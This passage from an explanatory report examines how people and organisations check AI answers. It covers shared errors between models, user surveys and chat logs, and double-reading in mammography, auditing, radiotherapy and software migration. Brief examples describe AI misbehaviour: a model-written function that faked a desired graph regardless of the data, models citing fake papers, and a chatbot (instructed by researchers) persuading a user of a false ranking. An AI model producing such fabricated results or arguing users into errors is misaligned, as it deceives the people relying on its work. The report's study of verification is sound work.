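Question format also matters, because two wrong answers are less likely to match on an open question than on one with a few options. For tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the right answer may itself be a matter of opinion.

Old results are hard to apply to new models because the models differ in strength. Stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be concentrated on questions that are difficult for every model or have a wrong answer in the key. If the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will appear to share an error. Ding found several science questions that seemed ambiguous or mislabelled. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

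All of these tests also used short questions with fixed answers, so they don't show how often two models would leave the same item out of a budget or misread a long contract in the same way.

### Disagreement as an alarm

One reply to these findings is that comparison is still useful because a disagreement shows the reader where to look. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) takes this position, calling agreement weak evidence of correctness and disagreement strong evidence that something needs attention. In a software migration project it describes, a wrong translation passed every check, and the researchers found the mistake only because they tried a second model to save money and its result differed.

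Kohli's figures support this reply. The majority of his nine models was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and at least one model disagreed with the majority on 251 of those. Checking every disagreement would have exposed 90% of the errors. But the models disagreed on 681 pairs, so a person would have had to check more than two thirds of the set. Checking 681 randomly chosen pairs would have exposed about 68% of the errors.

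Checking for disagreement between two models instead of among nine produces fewer alarms but misses more errors. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement between two of the classifiers exposed only about 40% of the errors made by the more accurate one. Cross-model perplexity also misses errors that the models share.

Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to investigate, but answers on which they agree are still worth checking. Someone who uses two models regularly can check a random sample of agreed answers against outside evidence to estimate how many errors the user misses. If 9% of agreed answers were wrong, as with Kohli's unanimous verdicts, a sample of 20 would contain at least one error about 85% of the time. Finding much rarer errors would take a larger sample.

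### Choosing a second model

The second model should first of all be good at the task. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. But that wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the difference between models. Reviews by the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash were no better than reviews by the original model.

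If two candidate models are about equally good, choosing the one from another developer is reasonable, though the benefit is likely to be small. People building a system can also measure how differently models write. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* describes a test that measures shared structure by how well two models' replies to the same everyday prompts compress together as computer files. Pairs whose replies had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers, though the relationship was modest. Majority votes by groups of five models selected with this test gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by other groups of equally accurate models.

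The most direct method is to give both models questions from one's own work whose answers are known, and count how many of the first model's errors the second does not repeat. A few dozen questions may produce too few errors to show which of two good candidates for the second model is better, but they can rule out a candidate that repeats most of the first model's errors.

A person may also be a more independent checker than another model. The error correlation between people and the AI was about 0.12 in the face-matching experiment and 0.15 in the dermatology experiment, lower than the averages for pairs of models in this section. But the tasks were different, and the people made more errors than the AI. Even so, a person who knows the subject may notice a mistake that several models share.

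## Surveys of how people check AI answers

When researchers ask people how they check AI answers, most of the methods people describe start after the answer appears. Hardly anyone mentions working something out beforehand.

### What the public reports

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,503 American adults from May 2025. The researchers work for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, and their sample resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. Among respondents, 70% said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% said it never does.

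An open question then asked whether people check AI results and, if so, why and how. One of the researchers sorted the 890 usable answers into overlapping categories:

| What people said | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They check at least sometimes | 669 | 75% |
| They always check (included above) | 117 | 13% |
| They check rarely or never | 216 | 24% |
| They compare the answer with other sources | 226 | 25% |
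| They check if the answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know | 99 | 11% |
| They compare several AI tools | "a few" | not given |

The 75% probably describes AI users, not all adults, because the number of people who replied (951) nearly matches the number who said they used AI (950). At least 443 of the 669 people who check didn't mention comparing the answer with another source. Many replies were short, so some of these people may compare sources without saying so.

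Kelley and colleagues mention nobody who worked out an answer before asking the AI. Prior knowledge, the nearest thing to a baseline, prompts some of the 11% to check, but the researchers don't count these people separately from those who just found an answer odd. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for something suspicious may not check when the errors are hard to spot.

Some people treat their knowledge as a reason not to check. One respondent said they might not look anything up if they knew enough about the subject to judge the answer themselves. Relying on that knowledge may be enough to catch a wrong date, but it's riskier for omissions, which most readers missed in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

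Others said that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." This objection applies even more strongly to working through a whole task before reading the AI's answer. But some respondents wanted to check and didn't know how. They preferred messages that told them to verify results to general warnings that AI makes mistakes, and several asked for specific instructions. "Write down your own estimate first" would be one such instruction, though the survey didn't ask respondents about it.

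### Checking at work

People have more reason to check when their job depends on the result. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week to describe three times they had done so. They said they had thought critically in 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%).

In their written explanations, 114 people said they compared the AI's output with outside sources or their own expertise. A nurse, for instance, checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. Another 23 people said they looked up the sources the AI had cited, and 125 said they applied a clear test, such as whether a piece of code ran.

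Only six people described setting a goal before they turned to the AI. One of them, who wanted to understand some code, first worked out what he was trying to achieve and what he needed to learn. A goal can serve as a partial list of what a good answer must contain, though it isn't itself an answer. A teacher in the survey used her knowledge as such a list when she asked for a picture about hand washing and noticed that the picture had no soap dispensers.

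The survey may overstate how common cross-checking is and understate how many people form a baseline, because of how the questionnaire was designed. Participants first read examples of critical thinking, and those who said they had done some chose from a list of six tactics. The first included checking the output against other sources. None involved answering the question before seeing the output, although people could write in a tactic of their own.

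Lee and colleagues also measured confidence on five-point scales. The odds that a person reported critical thinking halved with each extra point of confidence in the AI (e^−0.69 = 0.50). They rose by about 30% with each extra point of confidence in doing the task without AI (e^0.26 = 1.30), and by about 36% with each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output (e^0.31 = 1.36). These correlations suggest that the people best able to form a baseline are already the most likely to scrutinise an answer, but they don't show that making people more confident in themselves would make them check more.

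People who can't do the task themselves have fewer ways to check an AI's answer. In the same survey, 58 people said they found it hard to inspect the AI's output, for example because they didn't know enough about the subject, and 44 said they lacked time. A sales representative said they could lose their job if they missed a daily quota, so they had little time to think about the output.

### People who compare several models

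A second model could help people who can't judge an answer themselves, but surveys suggest that few people use one to check answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that the most common ways of checking were searching online, reading the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other internet users had said. The least common included comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was. Lee and colleagues also report that using another AI tool was less common than consulting documents or the web.

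The practice was more common among the graduate students in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 36 students at one American university for an hour each between May and September 2025. Twelve compared models, and 31 checked answers outside AI. Comparing models was more common among students who had learned English as a foreign language (7 of 15) than among native speakers (5 of 21), but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. In an hour's interview, people also mention habits that they might leave out of a one-line survey reply.

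One student described the method as "open them all together and compare the results". This sounds like blind answering, which can miss mistakes that the models share.

Checking AI answers against other sources can take so long that using AI no longer saves time. One student stopped asking models to find research papers because the results kept including fake ones, and picking out the real papers took at least as long as an ordinary search.

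Another student came close to a routine of forming an answer before asking the AI, mainly to protect their own skills. This doctoral student had relied on ChatGPT to write statistical code and found that they had forgotten how to do basic steps themselves. Then a graph stayed the same whatever data they put in. The AI had written a function that generated the result the student hoped to see, and the student had accepted it without noticing. The student now starts with Google Scholar and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and asks a model only if those fail. By then they have usually read enough to have something to compare its answer with.

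### What people can't report

Surveys and interviews can't show what share of AI errors people catch, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. If the student's graph had changed when the data did, the false function might have stayed in the code, and the student might still have told Viana and colleagues about checking the results. Surveys and interviews can collect accounts of errors people caught, such as a lawyer's discovery that AI had made up information. To measure the share caught, researchers need to know where the errors are.

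People's replies also seldom show when they formed the view they checked against. Someone who says an AI figure contradicted what they knew may have had a figure in mind beforehand or thought of one while reading. A view formed while reading may already be anchored on the AI's answer, as it was in the courtroom experiments by Agudo and colleagues. Researchers could ask whether people had written anything down before opening the AI, but neither of the two large surveys described above asked this.

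People can truthfully say they check AI answers even if they look up only one claim out of dozens. *WildClaims* (2025) examined 3,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT and found 121,905 factual claims in the replies, or about 41 per conversation. Many needed no checking, but the researchers estimate that 18% to 51% of the conversations contained at least one claim that did. Such claims appeared even when people had asked for help with editing or creative writing, where they might not think to check facts.

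People may also exaggerate how much they check. Kelley and colleagues asked about checking after several questions about AI's mistakes, which could have made people embarrassed to say no. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* moderately agreed that they often double-check answers, yet on average they were neutral on the statement that they check only when something seems obviously false.

### Records of what people do

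Logs of real conversations don't depend on users' memory or honesty. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 AI answers, each paired with the user's next message, to see whether users accepted, checked or challenged the answer. They found that checking and challenging were concentrated in some conversations. Of the answers they examined for references to sources, 31.9% referred to sources in some way, but only 1.33% contained a web address. People who say they read the AI's sources would often have had no link to open in these conversations.

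Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* found that users scrutinised Claude's work less when it had produced something that looked finished. According to The Decoder, the company analysed nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026, and in 12.3% of them Claude produced a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than users in other conversations, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. So users who stated their goal more clearly didn't necessarily compare the result with it.

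Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* acknowledges that these differences are only correlations. People may also have checked answers in ways Anthropic couldn't see, such as running the code on their own computer. Any study of chat logs has this problem, because the most common check people report, an online search, doesn't appear in the conversation. A low rate of checking in the logs therefore wouldn't prove that the survey replies were false.

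*The Decision to Verify* (2026) recorded whether people visited other websites or AI tools after a chatbot answered their question. Whether they checked depended most on the person, since some tended to check and others tended not to, whatever the circumstances. People who knew more about chatbots didn't check more often, but they gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong. Knowing how to judge what they found seems to have helped them more than checking often. People who trusted AI highly were less inclined to check elsewhere, and when they did, they were more favourable to AI sources, which may repeat the first model's mistake.

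*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on baselines. The researchers recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who used a GPT-4 chatbot for three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors in the chatbot's summary and 20 in its travel advice, and measured overreliance by how many remained in each person's work. In the ranking task, they compared people's scores with and without the chatbot.

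Liu and colleagues used a program to group similar sequences of actions and test whether they were associated with high or low overreliance. In the summary and travel tasks, one pattern linked to low overreliance was scrolling through the task page, with pauses, before doing anything else. They interpret this as careful reading, and some participants' accounts support that interpretation. One participant with low overreliance "had a rough outline" in mind, and another had an idea of what to say and changed the chatbot's text to fit it. Some wrote most of the summary themselves and added a few of the chatbot's sentences.

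This looks like a benefit of forming a baseline, but the experiment can't show that reading first prevented the errors, because careful people may both read the task and check the answer. The researchers also relied partly on scrolling to infer what people were thinking, and nobody had to write down an answer to the summary or travel task before using the chatbot.

In the travel task, people with high overreliance pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited it. Those with low overreliance pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. The time limit and the instruction to use the chatbot probably encouraged copying.

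Some people noticed a problem and still ended up with the wrong answer. In the ranking task, nine people in a group with high overreliance paused for a long time, then went back to question the chatbot. One person in this group asked, "But there is no air on the moon?", which shows that they knew something that could have exposed a mistake. But the researchers had told the chatbot to defend its false ranking, and it gave plausible reasons. One participant told the chatbot why they disagreed and reported that "it convinced me". These people had something to compare with the AI's answer, but they took the disagreement back to the same AI instead of looking for outside evidence.

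## Services and cases in which two answers were compared

People who disagree with an AI answer sometimes take the dispute back to the same AI. Organisations that compare answers every day usually decide in advance who will examine a disagreement and what evidence will settle it.

Breast screening services compared independent readings before they had AI. In Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict. If either suspects cancer, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Australia's programme also has two independent readers, but a third, highly experienced reader decides when they disagree, according to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*.

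In such a service, AI can either give a separate verdict, which the radiologists don't see until they have recorded their own, or mark suspicious areas for them as they read. The experiments on reading order described earlier each involved fewer than a hundred doctors, whereas trials of AI in screening have followed tens of thousands of women.

### Breast screening with separate readings

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, reported a trial called ScreenTrustCAD. Between April 2021 and June 2022, two radiologists and an AI separately read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Neither radiologist knew the other's verdict or the AI's. The AI scored each examination and flagged those that scored above a limit fixed before the trial. Lunit, which makes the AI software, was among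 the funders.

If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it. At this stage they could see the AI's score and its outline of the suspicious area. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have led to:

| | Two radiologists | AI and one radiologist | AI alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged for discussion | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
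| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

The hospital would have found 11 more cancers and recalled 73 fewer women if the AI had replaced one radiologist. The increase in cancers found is 4% (95% confidence interval 0 to 9%). For every 100,000 women, radiologists would have done 100,000 fewer readings and held about 1,560 more discussions.

The AI and the radiologists overlooked different cancers. The AI alone flagged 19 of the 269 cancers, and it missed 23 that at least one radiologist flagged. But these figures aren't enough to calculate coverage, because women whom nobody flagged had no further tests. A cancer that all three readers missed, which would be a false agreement, therefore doesn't appear in the table.

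### How the discussion treated the AI's flags

The totals imply that the AI alone flagged 1,898 women. The discussion recalled 87 of them, and 19 of those had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a later analysis of 54,991 women from the trial, which compared the AI's flags with the radiologists'. Its percentages give these figures for every 1,000 women flagged:

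| Flagged by | Recalled after discussion | Found to have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 142 | 5 |
| Both radiologists, but not the AI | 572 | 14 |
| The AI only | 46 | 10 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 386 | 97 |
| All three | 826 | 282 |

After discussion, women flagged by only one radiologist were recalled three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, but half as many cancers were found among them. A second radiologist's flag also counted for more than the AI's: 57% of women flagged by two radiologists but not the AI were recalled, compared with 39% of women flagged by one radiologist and the AI, although the latter group had about seven times as many cancers.

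The researchers suggest that radiologists may underrate the AI. They also suggest that the signs only the AI flagged may be harder for a person to see, so only the clearest cases may have been recalled after discussion. Nobody tested the women who were cleared in the discussion, so the trial can't yet show how many cancers were wrongly dismissed. When AuntMinnie reported the analysis in March 2025, the researchers had not yet examined the cancers that appeared after screening.

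The trial may also give a misleading idea of how a service with only one radiologist and the AI would work. When only the AI had flagged a woman, the people discussing her case knew that two colleagues had already cleared her. In a service with one radiologist, only one colleague would have cleared her, and they might recall more women. The AI also had some influence on the comparison with two radiologists, because the people discussing a case saw the AI's marks even when a radiologist had flagged the woman.

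The hospital replaced one of its two radiologists with the AI in June 2023. Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist* that the recall rate has since fallen by 26% and cancer detection has risen by 12.2%. These figures are encouraging, but without a control group they don't show how much of the improvement came from the AI. The women screened, the radiologists on duty and the discussions may all have changed over the same period.

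### Breast screening with the AI's marks in view

A larger Swedish trial, MASAI, let radiologists see the AI's findings. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the usual two readings. The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. This reduced the number of readings by 44%, which implies that about one examination in eight was read twice.

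Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The results include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. The numbers of cancers below also come from ecancer and Lund University.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
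| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that AI probably did not increase them by more than 20%, the limit set in advance. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without.

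If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Chance may explain some of this gap. The rest probably means that many of the extra cancers would have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or would never have caused harm. A radiologist quoted by Nicholls says that evidence about such unnecessary diagnoses is still short-term.

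MASAI also reports how many cancers screening did not find, a count ScreenTrustCAD has yet to report. Not all of these interval cancers were mistakes, because some tumours develop after a clear mammogram. But a service that counts them can at least look for false agreement and then go back to the old images. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the AI had given its highest score to about 45% of interval cancers, so it might have drawn attention to some that radiologists missed. It would also have flagged many healthy women, since most women with the highest score don't have cancer.

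MASAI, in which radiologists could see the AI's marks, found 29% more cancers, while ScreenTrustCAD found 4% more. The marks may not explain the difference, because the trials used different software, different limits and different groups of women, and MASAI also changed how many radiologists read each examination. Neither trial compared radiologists who saw the marks immediately with radiologists who recorded a verdict first. MASAI shows that a service can give good results without an independent baseline, but not whether adding one would improve them.

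### Auditors who form their own estimate

Disagreement is simple to define in a screening service, because each reader either flags a woman or doesn't. Auditors compare amounts of money, so they have to decide how large a gap matters. Company accounts contain many figures that nobody can know exactly, such as how much of what customers owe will never be paid.

Under AS 2501, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, auditors can test an accounting estimate in three ways. They can examine how the company arrived at it, develop an independent expectation, or look at what happened after the date of the accounts. An auditor who develops an independent expectation needs a reasonable basis for its assumptions and method. If some of the data come from the company, the auditor has to test those too, since an error in them would affect both the company's estimate and the auditor's.

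The standard doesn't set a percentage for the tolerated gap. An auditor's expectation can be a range if enough evidence supports it. Under a related standard, AS 2810, a figure outside the range is misstated by its distance from the nearest end. If a company expects to lose $4.0 million in unpaid bills and the auditor's range is $4.6 million to $5.4 million, the misstatement is $0.6 million. The auditor reports it to management, who can correct the accounts. If they don't, and the misstatement is large enough to matter to investors, the auditor can't give the accounts a clean opinion.

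If the range had started at $3.8 million, the company's figure would have passed. The auditor therefore needs evidence for the range as well as for the figures inside it.

The auditing standard AS 2305 applies to a broader kind of check, in which auditors compare recorded amounts with what they would expect. While planning the check, they consider how large a difference they can accept. If the actual difference is larger, they can ask management to explain it, but they ordinarily need other evidence to support the explanation. People who ask a chatbot to justify its own answer get an explanation but still lack that other evidence.

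AS 2501 doesn't require auditors to form their expectation before they see the company's figure, so they may still anchor on that figure. The standards also don't include data on how many errors auditors find using an independent expectation compared with the other two methods.

### Radiotherapy departments that calculate the dose again

In radiotherapy, planning software calculates how much radiation the machine must deliver from each direction to give a tumour the prescribed dose. Departments commonly check the result with a separate program that has its own description of the machine. The second calculation is often simpler, so physicists don't expect the two results to match exactly.

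For conventional treatments, 2011 guidance from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine suggests limits of roughly 2% to 5% on the difference between the two calculations, depending on how complicated the treatment is and how similar the two methods are. If the planning software calculates 200 units of radiation for one beam and the second program calculates 207, the difference is 3.5%. A physicist would look for the cause before treatment if the beam were simple, but might accept the same difference for a beam that crosses a lung.

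The lung is mostly air and absorbs less radiation than solid tissue, so a simple program that treats the whole body as water will overestimate how much radiation the beam needs. The physicist can correct for this and calculate again. If the two results still differ, they can compare the depth, beam size and other inputs used in each calculation, then measure the dose in a water tank or a plastic model.

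A tolerated gap that varies with the task is more useful than a single percentage for every task. It is small when two sound methods should agree closely and larger when they have a known reason to differ. But even a very small tolerated gap can't reveal an error in the input that both programs use. If someone enters the wrong prescription and both programs read it from the same file, the two results will agree.

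### Physics problems with wrong solutions

In tests of AI, people usually treat the human solution as correct and count any other answer as the AI's mistake. This becomes less reliable as models improve.

Suppose a model gets 2 of 100 problems wrong, and 5 of the human solutions contain errors. If no problem has both a model error and a human error, the model and the human solutions disagree on 7 problems, and the model is right on 5 of them. Anyone who automatically trusted the human solutions would reject those 5 correct answers.

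In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six published collections of physics problems and traced 63% of the error cases they examined to the collections themselves. Such errors appeared in all six, but in two of them, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most error cases came from the grading.

In many cases, the model had solved the problem correctly and the reference solution was wrong. For two of the collections, the experts repaired faulty problems where they could, either by correcting the solution or by adding an assumption the problem needed to have a single answer. When such an assumption is missing, the model's answer and the reference solution can differ even if both calculations are correct, because they rest on different assumptions.

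Auditors who recheck only the answers marked wrong will miss wrong answers that were marked right because they match a wrong solution. Such a recheck can raise the model's score but never lower it, so a fair estimate would also require rechecking a random sample of the answers marked right.

The audit found that these errors led tests to understate how well models solve problems with a definite answer. But when the researchers gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents made much less progress than similar agents had made in mathematics, so this ability may not extend to all physics research.

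### A faulty translation that passed its checks

The software migration mentioned earlier comes from *Beyond Leaderboards*, which describes an AI system that translates programs from the Oracle database to another, PostgreSQL. The system accepts a translation if it passes every available check. When a second model's answer differed from one accepted translation, the researchers read both and found that the accepted one was wrong.

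The researchers also had a better check than either model's judgment. They ran the original programs on a real Oracle database and compared what each program did before and after translation. In one run, the system accepted 114 of 216 pieces of code, but 25 of those 114 were wrong or impossible to verify. One translation updated a row that the original left alone. Another called the wrong procedure and finished without an error where the original would have reported one.

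The system rejected some correct translations. Programs sometimes stop with an error on purpose, and a faithful translation has to stop in the same way. Judging by the totals, 19 rejected pieces did this. Together with the 89 accepted pieces that matched Oracle's behaviour, that makes 108 pieces the researchers could show to be correct, though only on the inputs they tried.

In one run, the researchers read all 61 translations that had failed and ran the doubtful ones on Oracle:

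| Reason for the failure | Translations |
|---|---|
| The translation was wrong | 27 |
| The translation correctly reproduced an error | 14 |
| Oracle also rejected the test input | 8 |
| The testing system couldn't run the code properly | 8 |
| There was nothing to translate | 4 |

More than half of the alarms didn't come from a faulty translation. On another occasion, a network outage made the testing system record 109 failures. *Beyond Leaderboards* therefore recommends ruling out a fault in the test before blaming the model. Someone comparing two budgets would likewise check that both cover the same number of leaflets and the same tax before looking for a mistake in either.

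Agreement can also come from a faulty test. Colleagues of the researchers compared two databases by using each to search 31 short passages, and got identical results. With so few passages, both databases checked every one, so their rankings could not have differed. When the colleagues repeated the test on a realistic scale, one database built its search index between 8 and 226 times faster than the other. It helps to check whether a comparison could have shown a difference before taking agreement as reassurance.

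The discovery of the first faulty translation shows that a disagreement can expose an error that other checks missed, but not how often this happens. People are also more likely to write about a disagreement that revealed a serious mistake than about one that wasted their time. To measure how well comparison works, researchers would need to record every disagreement, whichever side was right, and check some of the agreed answers. The migration was also a test on 34 public example files. Undocumented rules in a company's own database might cause more errors and make them harder to recognise.

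### How the disagreements were settled

The cases used different evidence to settle a disagreement, and each method left something untested:

| Case | What settled the disagreement | What remained untested |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | A discussion, then more images and sometimes a biopsy | Women whom the discussion cleared |
| Auditing | Company records and later events, such as customers' payments | Errors small enough to stay within the range |
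| Radiotherapy | A comparison of the inputs, a new calculation or a measurement | Errors that both calculations received |
| Physics problems | Experts who reworked the problem | Answers that matched a wrong solution |
| Software migration | The original program, run on the original database | Inputs that nobody tried |

A third reader or a discussion is quick, but it adds another opinion that may share the mistakes of the first two. Radiologists who meet to discuss a flag can see who raised it, and judging by the Stockholm figures, this seems to affect their decision. A biopsy result doesn't depend on who raised the flag, but the procedure is invasive, so the hospital used it for only 414 of the 6,002 women flagged. The radiologists had already dismissed the flags for 4,286 others in discussion, without any further test.

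A new calculation is more useful if it shows why the two results differ. If a physicist corrects for the lung and the results then agree, the correction explains the difference and settles which figure to use. If the gap stays the same, the physicist has ruled out one cause and can look for another. Running a third program would produce a majority without explaining why the first two results differed.

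Running the original program gave the clearest results because the migration aimed to reproduce its behaviour, so the researchers didn't have to judge which translation looked better. Few other tasks have such a direct test. An auditor may have to wait months to learn which customers paid, and a screening service may wait two years for interval cancers to appear. Such late evidence cannot correct the original decision in time, but it can show which side tends to be wrong and whether the tolerated gap was too wide.
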